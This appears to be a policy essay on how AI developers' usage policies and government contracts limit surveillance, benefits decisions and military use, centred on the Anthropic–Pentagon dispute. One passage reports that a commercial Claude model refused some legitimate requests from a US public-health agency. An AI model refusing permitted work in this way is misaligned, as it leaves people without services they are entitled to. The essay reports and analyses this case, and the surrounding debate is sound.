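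OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (July 2026) sets out how the company decides such requests. OpenAI says it held listening sessions with staff and brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the process and give his independent judgement. The resulting principles commit OpenAI not to support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, or attempts to evade the law or oversight. They also rule out automated findings that someone meets the legal standard for arrest, surveillance or the denial of essential services.

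How much the surveillance limit protects people depends on how it is defined. OpenAI refuses to support domestic monitoring that is "unauthorized or unconstrained". That wording might still allow a programme that monitors everyone in the country, if a legislature has authorised it and there are some limits on how long officials can keep the data. A definition based on the scale of monitoring and the absence of individual suspicion would prohibit such a programme.

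Other parts of the definition are stricter. OpenAI will not support inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using them to disadvantage those people, or retaliating against anyone for lawfully exercising their rights. The rule against retaliation fits the arrests of foreign students over their views on Gaza. But a court did not rule against the government until six months after the visa programme became public, so a supplier asked to help in the first week would have had to judge the government's motives itself.

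OpenAI expects the principles to become clearer as it applies them to successive proposals, much as a common law system builds up "case law". This could make the company more consistent, because a sales team would find it harder to win approval for a use that colleagues had already refused to another agency. But common law courts generally publish their rulings, and an independent judge hears both sides. OpenAI plans to share its precedents only within the company, so the people under surveillance cannot read or contest them.

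### Cutting a housing benefit

Suppose a council has a model review its housing benefit cases, and the model recommends cutting one tenant's payment by £40 a week. Anthropic's policy is the clearest of the seven policies on this. It requires a qualified person to review the cut and be able to change it, and the council to tell the tenant that it used AI. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would also expect a person to be involved. Meta's Llama 4 policy would let the council leave the cut to the model alone unless doing so was discriminatory, unlawful or otherwise harmful. Mistral has no rule on this.

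The council could avoid Anthropic's requirements by asking Claude only to list the differences between the tenant's payslips and bank statements, then describing the list as internal analysis. The caseworker would decide on the cut, and Anthropic would not require the council to mention AI. But the list may influence the caseworker as much as a recommendation would, particularly if Claude leaves out a document that explains the differences. A rule covering any output that was a main reason for the cut would be harder to avoid but also harder to apply.

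### Ranking claimants for a fraud investigation

Suppose a welfare agency uses a model to rank 100,000 claimants by how likely they are to be cheating, so that investigators can start at the top. Anthropic's policy could forbid this or impose no special requirements on it.

If a benefit investigation counts as a law enforcement process, the ranking is forbidden because it suggests whom to investigate. Benefit fraud is a crime in many countries, and investigators may pass cases to prosecutors. But many checks are administrative and end in a letter or a corrected payment. The rules on public benefits may not apply to these checks either, since the ranking does not determine anyone's eligibility or payment. Those rules would then not require the agency to provide review or notice to the people on the list, most of whom are probably honest. If the agency froze payments to everyone near the top,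 however, it would be suspending benefits, and Anthropic would require review and disclosure.

Anthropic also bans scoring people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent". A fraud score looks a lot like a rating of trustworthiness. In 2024 Anthropic banned all such scoring. The new wording seems to allow it if the agency notifies people, though a strict reader could argue it requires both notice and consent.

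Anthropic allows analysis that people have agreed to, and gives fraud screening on a financial account as an example. A bank customer agrees to this in the account terms and can choose another bank. A benefit claimant may agree to similar terms, but refusing means going without the benefit. The EU's data protection regulation treats consent given to a public authority as doubtful because of this imbalance between the two sides. Often the agency does not ask for consent at all, because a statute lets it check claims. In either case, it would be a stretch to say that claimants have agreed to the screening. A developer that wants to permit it should do so openly and attach conditions, rather than rely on consent.

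Whether OpenAI's policy allows a fraud ranking depends on what goes into the ranking. The policy bans evaluating people on their personal traits or social behaviour, including by profiling. Amsterdam's Smart Check, which scored applicants partly on their assets and previous benefits, would be difficult to defend under that rule. A system that flagged only claims where the payslip did not match the tax record would be easier to defend. Microsoft bans predictive profiling that leads to unfair or "unfavorable" treatment. Read literally, that would rule out any fraud ranking based on predictions, because investigators treat the people at the top less favourably.

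### Writing code for income averaging

In the third case, an agency asks a model to write software that issues debts using Robodebt's method of dividing each person's annual income by 26. The model writes the code once and never receives a claimant's file.

Anthropic's requirements for high-risk uses apply to recommendations about individuals, and the code is not such a recommendation. If the agency instead sent each file to Claude to do the arithmetic, the fixed-rule exclusion would apply, because Claude would exercise no judgement about the individual. If the agency asked only for a way to estimate fortnightly income and Claude proposed averaging, Claude would have exercised judgement about a method that affects every claimant, but not about any individual claimant. As worded, the exclusion exempts the formula in all these cases.

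Other clauses might stop it. Anthropic forbids illegal uses, and Robodebt was unlawful, but the Australian government took more than three years to concede this. Anthropic also forbids abusive debt collection that exploits people's economic situation. In hindsight that describes Robodebt fairly well, but a developer reading the request in 2016 would have seen only a formula that divided annual income by 26.

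OpenAI's rule fits the case better. An agency that uses a model to build a system that issues debt notices without human review is arguably using it to automate a high-stakes action, even if the model is no longer involved when the first notice goes out. One could object that the agency's software does the automating and the model only wrote that software. OpenAI does not settle this point, and the same doubt applies to Google's ban on automated decisions and Microsoft's rule on applications built with its services.

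Anthropic could narrow its exclusion to rules that are set by law and applied to the facts the law makes relevant. An age limit would qualify, but income averaging would not, because it does not use the fortnightly income on which the benefit depended. Someone would still have to ask the agency which law the formula implements, which is a reasonable question for a customer that wants to issue debts automatically.

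### Exceptions for governments

The published rules might not apply to a police force or benefits agency. Anthropic's policy has a government exception clause that lets the company agree different use restrictions with a government customer to suit the customer's "public mission and legal authorities". Anthropic must first judge that the contract's restrictions and the safeguards are adequate to limit the potential harm. The June 2024 policy contains the same clause, word for word.

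Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* explains the company's first use of the clause, when it made two models available to American intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for example to combat human trafficking, uncover sabotage campaigns or warn of military activity. The bans on censorship, disinformation campaigns, weapons and malicious hacking still applied to them. At first, the exceptions covered only models that Anthropic placed at the second level of its risk scale.

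The clause is much broader than that first use. It does not mention foreign intelligence, and any government body could in principle qualify, including a city police force. Every restriction is negotiable, so Anthropic could agree to relax even its ban on finding content to censor. It could also use the clause to set tighter terms than the public policy. Anthropic alone decides, and it does not commit to publishing the contracts, naming the agencies or telling the people affected.

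The other companies are no more open about their exceptions. OpenAI may grant a partner an exception after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. Each exception covers only that partner, use and set of conditions. Google may make an exception when it judges that substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. Microsoft writes some of its exceptions into the rules. For instance, it bans inferring people's sensitive attributes without their explicit consent, except when a government body does so lawfully, under judicial oversight, in a country with a fair and independent judiciary. The public can see what this exception is, but not who decides whether a country's courts are independent.

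Meta invites government agencies to ask about prohibited uses and considers requests case by case, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. In November 2024 it opened Llama to American defence and security agencies and their contractors, and reportedly to similar agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Startup Daily. The policy for the later Llama 4 still bans military use and espionage and does not mention the exception.

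A policy without an exception clause offers no guarantee either, because a developer and an agency can normally agree to change their contract. Readers of Anthropic's clause at least know that the published rules may not apply. Secrecy about particular operations is often justified, but a developer could disclose how many exceptions it had granted, to what kinds of agency and from which rules, without exposing those operations. People would then know whether a ban on, say, predictive policing applied to their own police.

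### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that a public body can run it on its own computers. Meta confirms that it cannot see the inputs or outputs of a downloaded Llama model unless someone sends them to it. If Meta learns of a breach, it can still claim that the user has broken the licence, but it cannot cut off the user's access to the model. According to Startup Daily, Reuters revealed in 2024 that Llama had been used for military purposes in China despite Meta's ban.

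By contrast, when customers use models that Meta runs itself, the company keeps what they send for as long as it needs to check for policy violations. Under the terms recorded in August 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in company terms, these customers are also subject to a separate usage policy.

Other downloadable models come without any usage policy. Mistral states that its policy does not apply to its open-source models, or to products running on a customer's or partner's infrastructure. A benefits agency that hosts a Mistral model itself is therefore bound only by the licence and the law. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced. This standard open-source licence does not restrict how people use the model. Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, recommends Muse Glimmer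 for private work such as document analysis, which makes up much of a benefits office's work.

A licence restriction can still influence a public body that wants to follow the rules. The body's lawyers will read the licence before it buys a product built on the model, and an auditor or staff member can point to a breach. The restriction will have little effect on a security service that hides what it is doing.

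When an agency rents computing power instead of using its own, the cloud company can impose some limits that a model's developer has not. Microsoft changed its terms in 2026 to make clear that its code of conduct also covers models on its platform that it does not supply. An agency that ran an open model there would be subject to Microsoft's ban on face recognition for American police, even if the model's developer had set no such limit.

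Running a downloaded model also has advantages for citizens. Their files can stay on the agency's computers, the developer cannot alter the model between claims, and outside experts can test the version the agency uses. To keep both these benefits and its restrictions, a developer could let an agency run the model on the agency's premises under a contract that requires regular reports and independent inspection. This works only if the weights are not already public.

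## Contract terms and the dispute over "any lawful use"

A government contract usually bundles several documents, among them the order, the government's standard clauses and the supplier's terms, which include its usage policy. An order-of-precedence clause determines which document prevails when they conflict. If the government's clauses rank higher than the supplier's terms, they override any part of the usage policy that contradicts them. The parties can also agree to replace parts of the policy, as Anthropic's government exception clause allows.

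Precedence matters only when terms conflict. Suppose a developer's usage policy requires a benefits agency to tell claimants that it used AI. If the agency's contract has no term on permitted uses, that requirement still applies. If the contract lets the agency use the model for any lawful purpose, and no law requires the notice, the agency can argue that the requirement does not bind it. Claimants would then receive no notice, even though the policy on the developer's website would still require it.

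An all-lawful-use clause lets a government use a model for any purpose the law permits. It replaces the developer's judgment of what is acceptable with the government's own lawyers' interpretation of the law. This can matter a great deal where legislators have not yet addressed what AI makes possible, though it may matter little where the law is detailed and courts enforce it.

### Buying location data on residents

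Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an example of such a gap in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026): the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. Agencies have taken the view that the ruling does not apply to data anyone can buy.

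Suppose an agency buys a month of location records for 500,000 phones in one city, with a reading every ten minutes. That is more than two billion readings, too many for analysts to go through. Ordinary software can work out where each phone is kept overnight. A language model can then match that address to public records, note visits to a clinic, a mosque or a union office, and write a paragraph about each resident. Most of the individual facts are harmless, but an official could use the profile to decide whom to question or threaten.

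If the contract forbids mass domestic surveillance, the agency may not use the model to build the profiles, even if it bought the records legally. The developer and the agency could still argue over what counts as "mass" if the agency bought records on only the 300 people who attended a protest. Under an all-lawful-use clause, the agency may build all 500,000 profiles if its lawyers conclude that the law allows it. The developer would have to show that the lawyers were wrong, and the residents could hardly sue because they do not know about the profiles.

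### Anthropic's two limits

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Anthropic's models for more than a year under a contract that prohibited certain uses. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the history, most of which is undisputed. By January 2026 the department's terms were looser than Anthropic's public policy and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

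Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the department used the model. The government version of Claude gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the scoring system could not block anything.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new internal platform, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. According to an analysis on LexBlog, the department wanted usage policies to impose no limits beyond those in statute.

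Anthropic defended the surveillance limit by arguing that existing law was not written for what AI can do, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It defended the weapons limit mainly by arguing that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets by themselves.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from contracts over dangers such as spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, because the first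 meant treating Claude as a danger to national security and the second meant treating it as essential. He refused on 26 February, acknowledged that the department could choose another supplier, and offered to help with the handover.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

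#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on almost every claim on 27 August. She accepted that the department could buy from whomever it liked, but found that the government had gone much further to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment. She also found that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government had first argued that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models after delivery, but it had backed away from this by the time of the ruling, and Lin treated it as undisputed that no such access existed.

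On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That act defines a supply chain risk partly as the danger that someone will manipulate a system to "deny" or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile actors. The majority held that the definition required no bad motive and that "deny" meant declining to grant or allow something, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but it quotes the opinion at length.

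Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Defense Department considers unreasonable. If the ruling stands, a company that wants to sell to the department is safer with limits it does not intend to enforce, which would not help the people those limits are supposed to protect.

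On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### OpenAI's agreement with the department

OpenAI signed its own agreement for the department's classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It published part of the wording the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to conditions. Any handling of private information for intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, and with a list of surveillance laws and directives. The department may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information "as consistent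 with these authorities".

That wording would have done little to protect the 500,000 residents in the example. The department could say that information anyone can buy is not private, and the final phrase ties the ban to the same laws that may permit the purchase. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* made the general point that OpenAI was treating compliance with the law as a sufficient safeguard, although the government considers some mass surveillance lawful.

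On 2 March, OpenAI and the department added language that rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of US persons or nationals, expressly including through the purchase or use of commercially acquired personal data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

This is an improvement because building the profiles would now clearly fall under the ban's wording, but gaps remain. The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" introduces the new limit, and a government lawyer could read the limit as forbidding only surveillance that is already illegal. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could allow a search aimed at foreigners that also collects data on Americans. In American surveillance law, a "U.S. person" is generally a citizen or permanent resident, so the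 ban might not protect the foreign students whose posts officials reviewed in 2025. The ban also does not bind immigration agents, who work for a different department.

OpenAI also says its contract refers to surveillance laws as they exist today, so that a later change in the law would not expand what the department may do. The published wording gives a date for a directive on weapons but not for the legal authorities for surveillance. If another part of the contract limits those authorities to their current versions, OpenAI could show this by publishing that part.

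#### Checking that the department complies

OpenAI described much stronger enforcement arrangements than Anthropic had. The department reaches the model only through the cloud, and OpenAI runs the safety systems around it, including classifiers that can check for forbidden uses. OpenAI staff with security clearance work alongside the government, and the company can terminate the contract if the department breaks it. A source quoted in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) said that building safe infrastructure and overseeing what happens after delivery was "the whole game".

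The public cannot confirm most of this. The Intercept sued for the department's AI contracts and received more than 400 pages, many heavily blacked out. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's 27 February contract. The papers released so far for Google and xAI have no such section, but their contracts for the classified networks, which The Intercept was still waiting for, could include one.

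One document described national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the department had proposed this language and the company had rejected it. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. There is little evidence that the contract promised the department a model that would seldom refuse.

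### What civilian agencies' contracts require

The agencies that run federal benefits and immigration can buy AI through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other federal agencies. In March 2026, days after the break with Anthropic, GSA circulated a draft clause that would have brought the Pentagon's position into civilian contracts. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given agencies an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", and it would have overridden any conflicting terms.

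The draft did not require a supplier to retrain its model, so refusals learned in training could have stayed. But it would have restricted filters that the supplier added around the model if they went beyond what the law requires, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). The draft also made the company that signed with GSA responsible for every firm that supplied it. An integrator could therefore have promised an agency every lawful use while its own licence from the developer forbade some of them, and would then have had to break one of the two contracts.

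A little-noticed paragraph at the end of the draft would have let an agency and a supplier revise the licence terms for a particular order. A benefits agency, for example, could have agreed not to rank claimants for fraud, but the draft would not have required it to.

After strong objections from industry, GSA's June draft dropped the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The final clause took effect on 19 October, and officials may also add it to existing contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the main changes since June and does not mention either provision returning. Civilian agencies therefore probably have no general right to every lawful use, although any of them could still negotiate for one.

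The final clause still takes precedence over conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). But if the contract doesn't address permitted uses, a developer's ban on a use such as predictive policing doesn't conflict with it and should still apply. The developer has a weaker case for reading an agency's prompts to check for abuse. The clause lets service providers access government data for purposes such as security and maintenance, but "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. An agency could argue that checking for breaches of the developer's own policy isn't necessary for that.

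The clause also lets the government suspend use of a model at any time. The June draft had allowed this only until the supplier fixed performance problems. Suppliers must report within seven days any material change that weakens a model's guardrails or makes its output more biased or less accurate, and the government may run its own tests. These are useful protections against a developer altering a model between one claim and the next, but they all favour the agency. Will reports no matching duty on an agency to tell the supplier when it uses the model for a new purpose.

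In April 2025, the White House budget office issued two memoranda on how agencies should use and buy AI. Under M-25-21, before agencies used AI as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or access to services, they had to test the system, assess its impact, and arrange monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. They had to stop using a system that fell short unless a senior official granted a waiver. M-25-22, on buying AI, was mostly about protecting government data and avoiding dependence on one supplier. The memoranda made agencies responsible for protecting citizens and gave them the power to suspend a system, but gave suppliers no way to act if an agency failed in that duty.

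Anthropic continued to sell to civilian agencies after its break with the Defense Department. On 27 October, GSA expanded its agreement with the company, giving federal agencies a 40% discount on usage with no minimum purchase, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). State agencies, such as those in Nevada and Maryland, negotiate their own contracts.

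### The European model clauses

Under the EU's model contractual clauses for AI, the buyer writes down what the system is for. GSA's March draft, by contrast, let the supplier forbid almost nothing. The European clauses grew out of terms that Amsterdam drew up in 2018, and a group of public buyers working with the European Commission updated them in 2025 to fit the AI Act. Public bodies can choose whether to include them in a contract.

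In the version for high-risk systems, an annex describes the system's intended purpose. The supplier must manage the risks of that purpose and of misuse it can reasonably foresee, design the system to keep logs, and make human oversight possible. It must also help the public body explain to a person how the system contributed to a decision, and cooperate with audits.

Suppose a city buys a model to check whether welfare applications are complete, then wants to use it to build profiles from location data. The new use falls outside the annex, so the supplier's commitments on risk and testing do not cover it. Even if the profiling were legal, the city would have to agree a new description with the supplier, which an all-lawful-use clause would not require.

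The European clauses mainly protect the public body from its supplier, so they do little to help the supplier find out if the city ignores the annex. They also suit a finished product with one purpose better than a general-purpose model that thousands of officials use for many different tasks. For such a model, the parties could list the purposes that lead to adverse decisions and leave the rest open.

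### Terms a developer could ask for

A contract can give a developer some of the knowledge and control it lacks as a supplier. The known agreements include some of the terms it would need.

| Term | What it would do | What the parties are known to have agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Named uses | Rule out a use even where the law permits it | Anthropic's earlier defence contract banned mass surveillance of Americans; OpenAI's amended one bans deliberate monitoring of US persons |
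| Notice of new uses | Tell the developer before an agency moves from, say, reading payslips to ranking claimants | OpenAI's services may not go to defence intelligence agencies without a new agreement; no general duty of notice is public |
| Logs | Let a reviewer reconstruct what the model recommended and what the official did | Anthropic's government model recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see |
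| Audit access | Let the developer or an independent examiner check how the agency uses the model | OpenAI says it can verify its limits itself; the government redacted the contract's oversight section |
| Right to suspend | Let the developer stop a forbidden use | OpenAI says it can terminate for a breach; GSA's clause gives the government a right to suspend |

All the supplier-side terms in the last column come from defence contracts. No published contract with a benefits or immigration agency gives the developer notice of new uses or a right to audit. Contracts with these terms may exist, since few of these agencies' contracts with developers are public.

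Notice of new uses is probably the most useful of the five for the effort it takes a benefits agency. The agency only has to send one email, which involves no personal data, and the developer would receive it before anyone had lost a payment. If a contract names a limit but doesn't require notice, logs or audits, the developer has to rely on the customer to report its own breaches, as Anthropic did at the Pentagon.

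### The fear that a supplier will switch off a public service

Officials object that a supplier able to enforce limits on use could interrupt a service people depend on. Hegseth made this objection in his remark about a veto. If a developer suspected misuse and suspended a benefits agency's access on a Friday, for example, thousands of claims could go unpaid on Monday.

In Anthropic's case the fear had little basis, because the company could not reach its models once the Defense Department had them. The fear is better founded for most civilian agencies, which use models through the cloud and can lose access in minutes. Yet the Defense Department accepted a cloud service from OpenAI, which has much more control over its model than Anthropic ever had. This suggests that the department objected more to the limits, and to Anthropic's public defence of them, than to a supplier's technical power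 to interrupt its work.

The department does depend on Claude. It wanted Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months after declaring the company a risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Restrictions can also obstruct legitimate work while a model remains available. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. In an epidemic, even a short delay from such refusals could matter. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem, and the District Court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

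A contract can reduce the danger by limiting what the developer may suspend. If an agency used a model to cut benefits without review, the developer could block only the recommendations to refuse or reduce a payment, while the model kept sorting documents and recommending approvals. The developer could also give the agency written notice and time to fix the problem. GSA's June draft offered suppliers the same protection before the government could terminate a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

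A notice period leaves the people the limit is meant to protect exposed until it ends. Thirty days is reasonable if an agency has failed to send its logs, but far too long if it is using the model to choose whom to detain. The contract should allow an immediate stop for uses that threaten someone's liberty or income, and a slower process for everything else. The agency will also need staff who can process claims by hand, but it needs them anyway because models fail and GSA's clause lets the government suspend the model at any time.

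## Whether a company may refuse an elected government

Some officials would object to a company limiting what an elected government may lawfully do, even if the developer could never interrupt a public service. They argue that elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters and courts, and that a company that controls an essential tool and sets conditions on its use is in effect governing. They conclude that companies should sell to governments for all lawful uses and let legislators set the limits.

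### The case for deference

Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Pentagon's AI work, made this argument during the dispute with Anthropic. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), he said that Congress writes the laws, and that his department obeys them and would not let a single supplier "dictate a new set of policies" that went beyond them. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Ben Thompson quotes Luckey with approval in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* and adds that Amodei is neither elected nor accountable to the public. According to Semafor, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he was "terrified" of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government.

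Voters and courts can only correct what they know about. Two American civil liberties groups argued in support of Anthropic that surveillance law is weakly enforced and open to abuse (ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026)). In Michigan, more than nine in ten people accused of fraud never reached a judge. But weak government accountability is still better than none. Australians eventually got a royal commission and refunds, whereas Michigan's suppliers settled without a trial, and voters could not remove them. If someone must have the last word on how strict a welfare system is, it should be the government.

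It is less clear that a supplier's conditions take the final decision away from an elected government. Luckey's example, as Wiblin (2026) summarises it, is a ban on targeting innocent civilians, which would give the supplier a say in who counts as a civilian. A ban on "unfair" fraud scores would raise the same problem, because a developer that decides what is unfair is making welfare policy. Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that he had inherited 25 pages of prohibitions, including one on planning missile strikes, and that Anthropic suggested he call whenever he needed an exception. Anthropic called this account "patently false". But Michael is right that nobody can foresee every exception a department of three million people will need.

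A developer also keeps some influence over a model after the sale. The appeals court majority that ruled against Anthropic in September noted that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. The majority said the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

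A government can reject a developer's conditions and buy elsewhere. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, agrees that Lockheed Martin should not choose which missions its F-35 fighters fly. He still concludes that Anthropic may keep its limits and the Pentagon may find another vendor, which it did within hours. A small benefits agency locked in to one supplier cannot switch, so a developer that sets conditions there comes much closer to governing. The developer can reduce this problem by publishing its conditions before the sale and making them precise enough for the agency to apply without asking permission.

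An agency that demands all lawful uses also treats the silence of Congress as a decision. Congress has not voted to let agencies use AI to build profiles from purchased data, so the agency's own lawyers would decide whether it can. They work for an elected president, but Congress would have no part in the choice.

Thompson's second argument, which he calls more "brutal", does not depend on democracy. If AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons, he writes, no state will tolerate a company with independent control of it, so Anthropic must submit or expect the government to destroy the company. Wiblin replies that an action can be predictable without being acceptable. He adds that a government with this fear would regulate the whole industry instead of punishing one company over a contract. Thompson's argument gives a company a reason to be careful, but it does not show that it has a duty to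 obey.

### The case for limits

The case for allowing refusal starts from the claim that law lags behind what AI makes easy. The people harmed are often few, poor or without a vote. A supplier that sells a product knowing it will probably cause harm contributes to that harm, and refusing to sell does not amount to governing. A company may therefore refuse some lawful uses, and sometimes it should.

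#### Law that lags behind

Many legal protections worked partly because surveillance and investigation took a lot of labour. Thompson concedes in Stratechery that many supposed safeguards were mostly "friction", which AI removes. Purchased location records, for example, threatened privacy less when analysts had to read them by hand. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) describes another safeguard that automation can remove. Soldiers and civil servants must obey the law themselves, and they worry about prosecution, their reputations and their consciences. An AI system built only to obey would have none of these reasons to resist an abuse.

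Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that the military had no interest in it, according to DW. Thompson's answer to gaps in the law is to pass new laws. He has a point, because any company can claim that the law has fallen behind on a subject it cares about. But a temporary limit leaves the legislature free to decide either way, whereas a person whom officials have already questioned or deported because of a profile cannot get that time back. A company that refuses because the law has fallen behind should name the gap and the law that would close it. If legislators then consider the practice and authorise it, the company needs a different reason to keep refusing.

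#### People whom elections do not protect

Only about one in 450 Dutch residents is a recognised victim of the childcare benefits scandal. The cabinet resigned over the scandal, yet the prime minister's party won the most seats in the election two months later. The foreign students American officials tried to deport could not vote.

Constitutions and courts exist to protect people such as benefit claimants. A company has no mandate from claimants, who are not its customers and whom it rarely consults. The limits it sets can also leave people out. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon protected only Americans from mass surveillance, and Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* objects that AI companies treat users elsewhere as acceptable collateral. A developer can better justify its limits if it bases them on rights that courts and treaties already recognise,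 such as the right to a hearing, than if it guesses what claimants would want.

#### Helping to cause a harm

Privacy International argues that governments can process data on this scale only because of their contracts with AI and cloud companies. It suggests that cloud providers may have hoped to avoid scrutiny by not knowing how customers used their services. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company should act on harms it contributes to.

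A general-purpose supplier could argue that it is no more responsible for each use of its models than an electricity company is for what police do with its electricity. Altman made a similar argument after OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. He told staff that they might approve of one military strike and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that" (quoted in Techdirt's *Anthropic stories*).

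The comparison with electricity fails when the supplier knows a lot about the harm or its product does much of the harmful work. Claude wrote the Chinese police academy student's list of people for police to summon, whereas an electricity company would only have supplied the power. A developer shares responsibility for the next wrongful accusation if it has seen appeal figures like Michigan's and still supplies the model unchanged, but not merely because it dislikes the minister in charge.

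#### Declining to sell

Wiblin argues that the freedom to turn down work is part of democracy, and that it is states such as China and North Korea that do not let companies refuse. This is convincing if the company refuses at the outset, but less so once officials depend on the product. After American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, an Anthropic executive reportedly asked the contractor Palantir about Claude's role in the raid. Michael told Pirate Wires he feared that Anthropic might withdraw its software during an operation. Anthropic disputes this account, and Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

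If a company announces in advance that it will not support automatic benefit cuts, the agency can make other arrangements. But a company that approves or vetoes each batch of cuts after the agency has dismissed its caseworkers is close to running the programme.

### If a rival takes the job

Altman warned OpenAI's staff that a competitor, apparently Elon Musk's xAI, might tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want", according to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*. If careful companies leave, less careful ones will do the work. Rozenshtein likewise expects the government to get unrestricted AI from someone else and concludes that only legislation can constrain it.

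The share of the expected harm that a refusal prevents is roughly

1 − q × r

where q is the chance that another supplier takes the job and r is the harm its model would do, relative to the harm the refusing company's model would have done. If q is 90% and the replacement does 80% as much harm, refusing prevents 28% of the harm. If the replacement has worse safeguards and does 120% as much, refusing increases the expected harm by 8%. Altman's argument therefore depends on OpenAI's safeguards working better than a rival's. A company that accepts every lawful use and cannot see what the customer does has little basis for claiming this.

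The formula leaves out how a refusal changes a rival's terms. Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of AI, but three days after OpenAI signed its own agreement, OpenAI amended it to ban deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data. Lawfare attributes the amendments to a backlash, and Techdirt cites a 295% jump in ChatGPT uninstalls the day after the deal. Far fewer people would have examined OpenAI's wording without Anthropic's public refusal. Competition can also weaken limits, and critics in Tom's Guide fear a race to loosen them.

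Refusal achieves least when the government can do the job with an open model. A police force with competent engineers could sort complaints by political content on its own computers, even if every leading developer refused to help. Refusal achieves more when the government needs the strongest model, or needs the developer's staff to make it work. Even when refusal doesn't change what the government does, it keeps the company from taking part. If "someone else would do it" were a full excuse, ten willing suppliers could all use it and none would be responsible.

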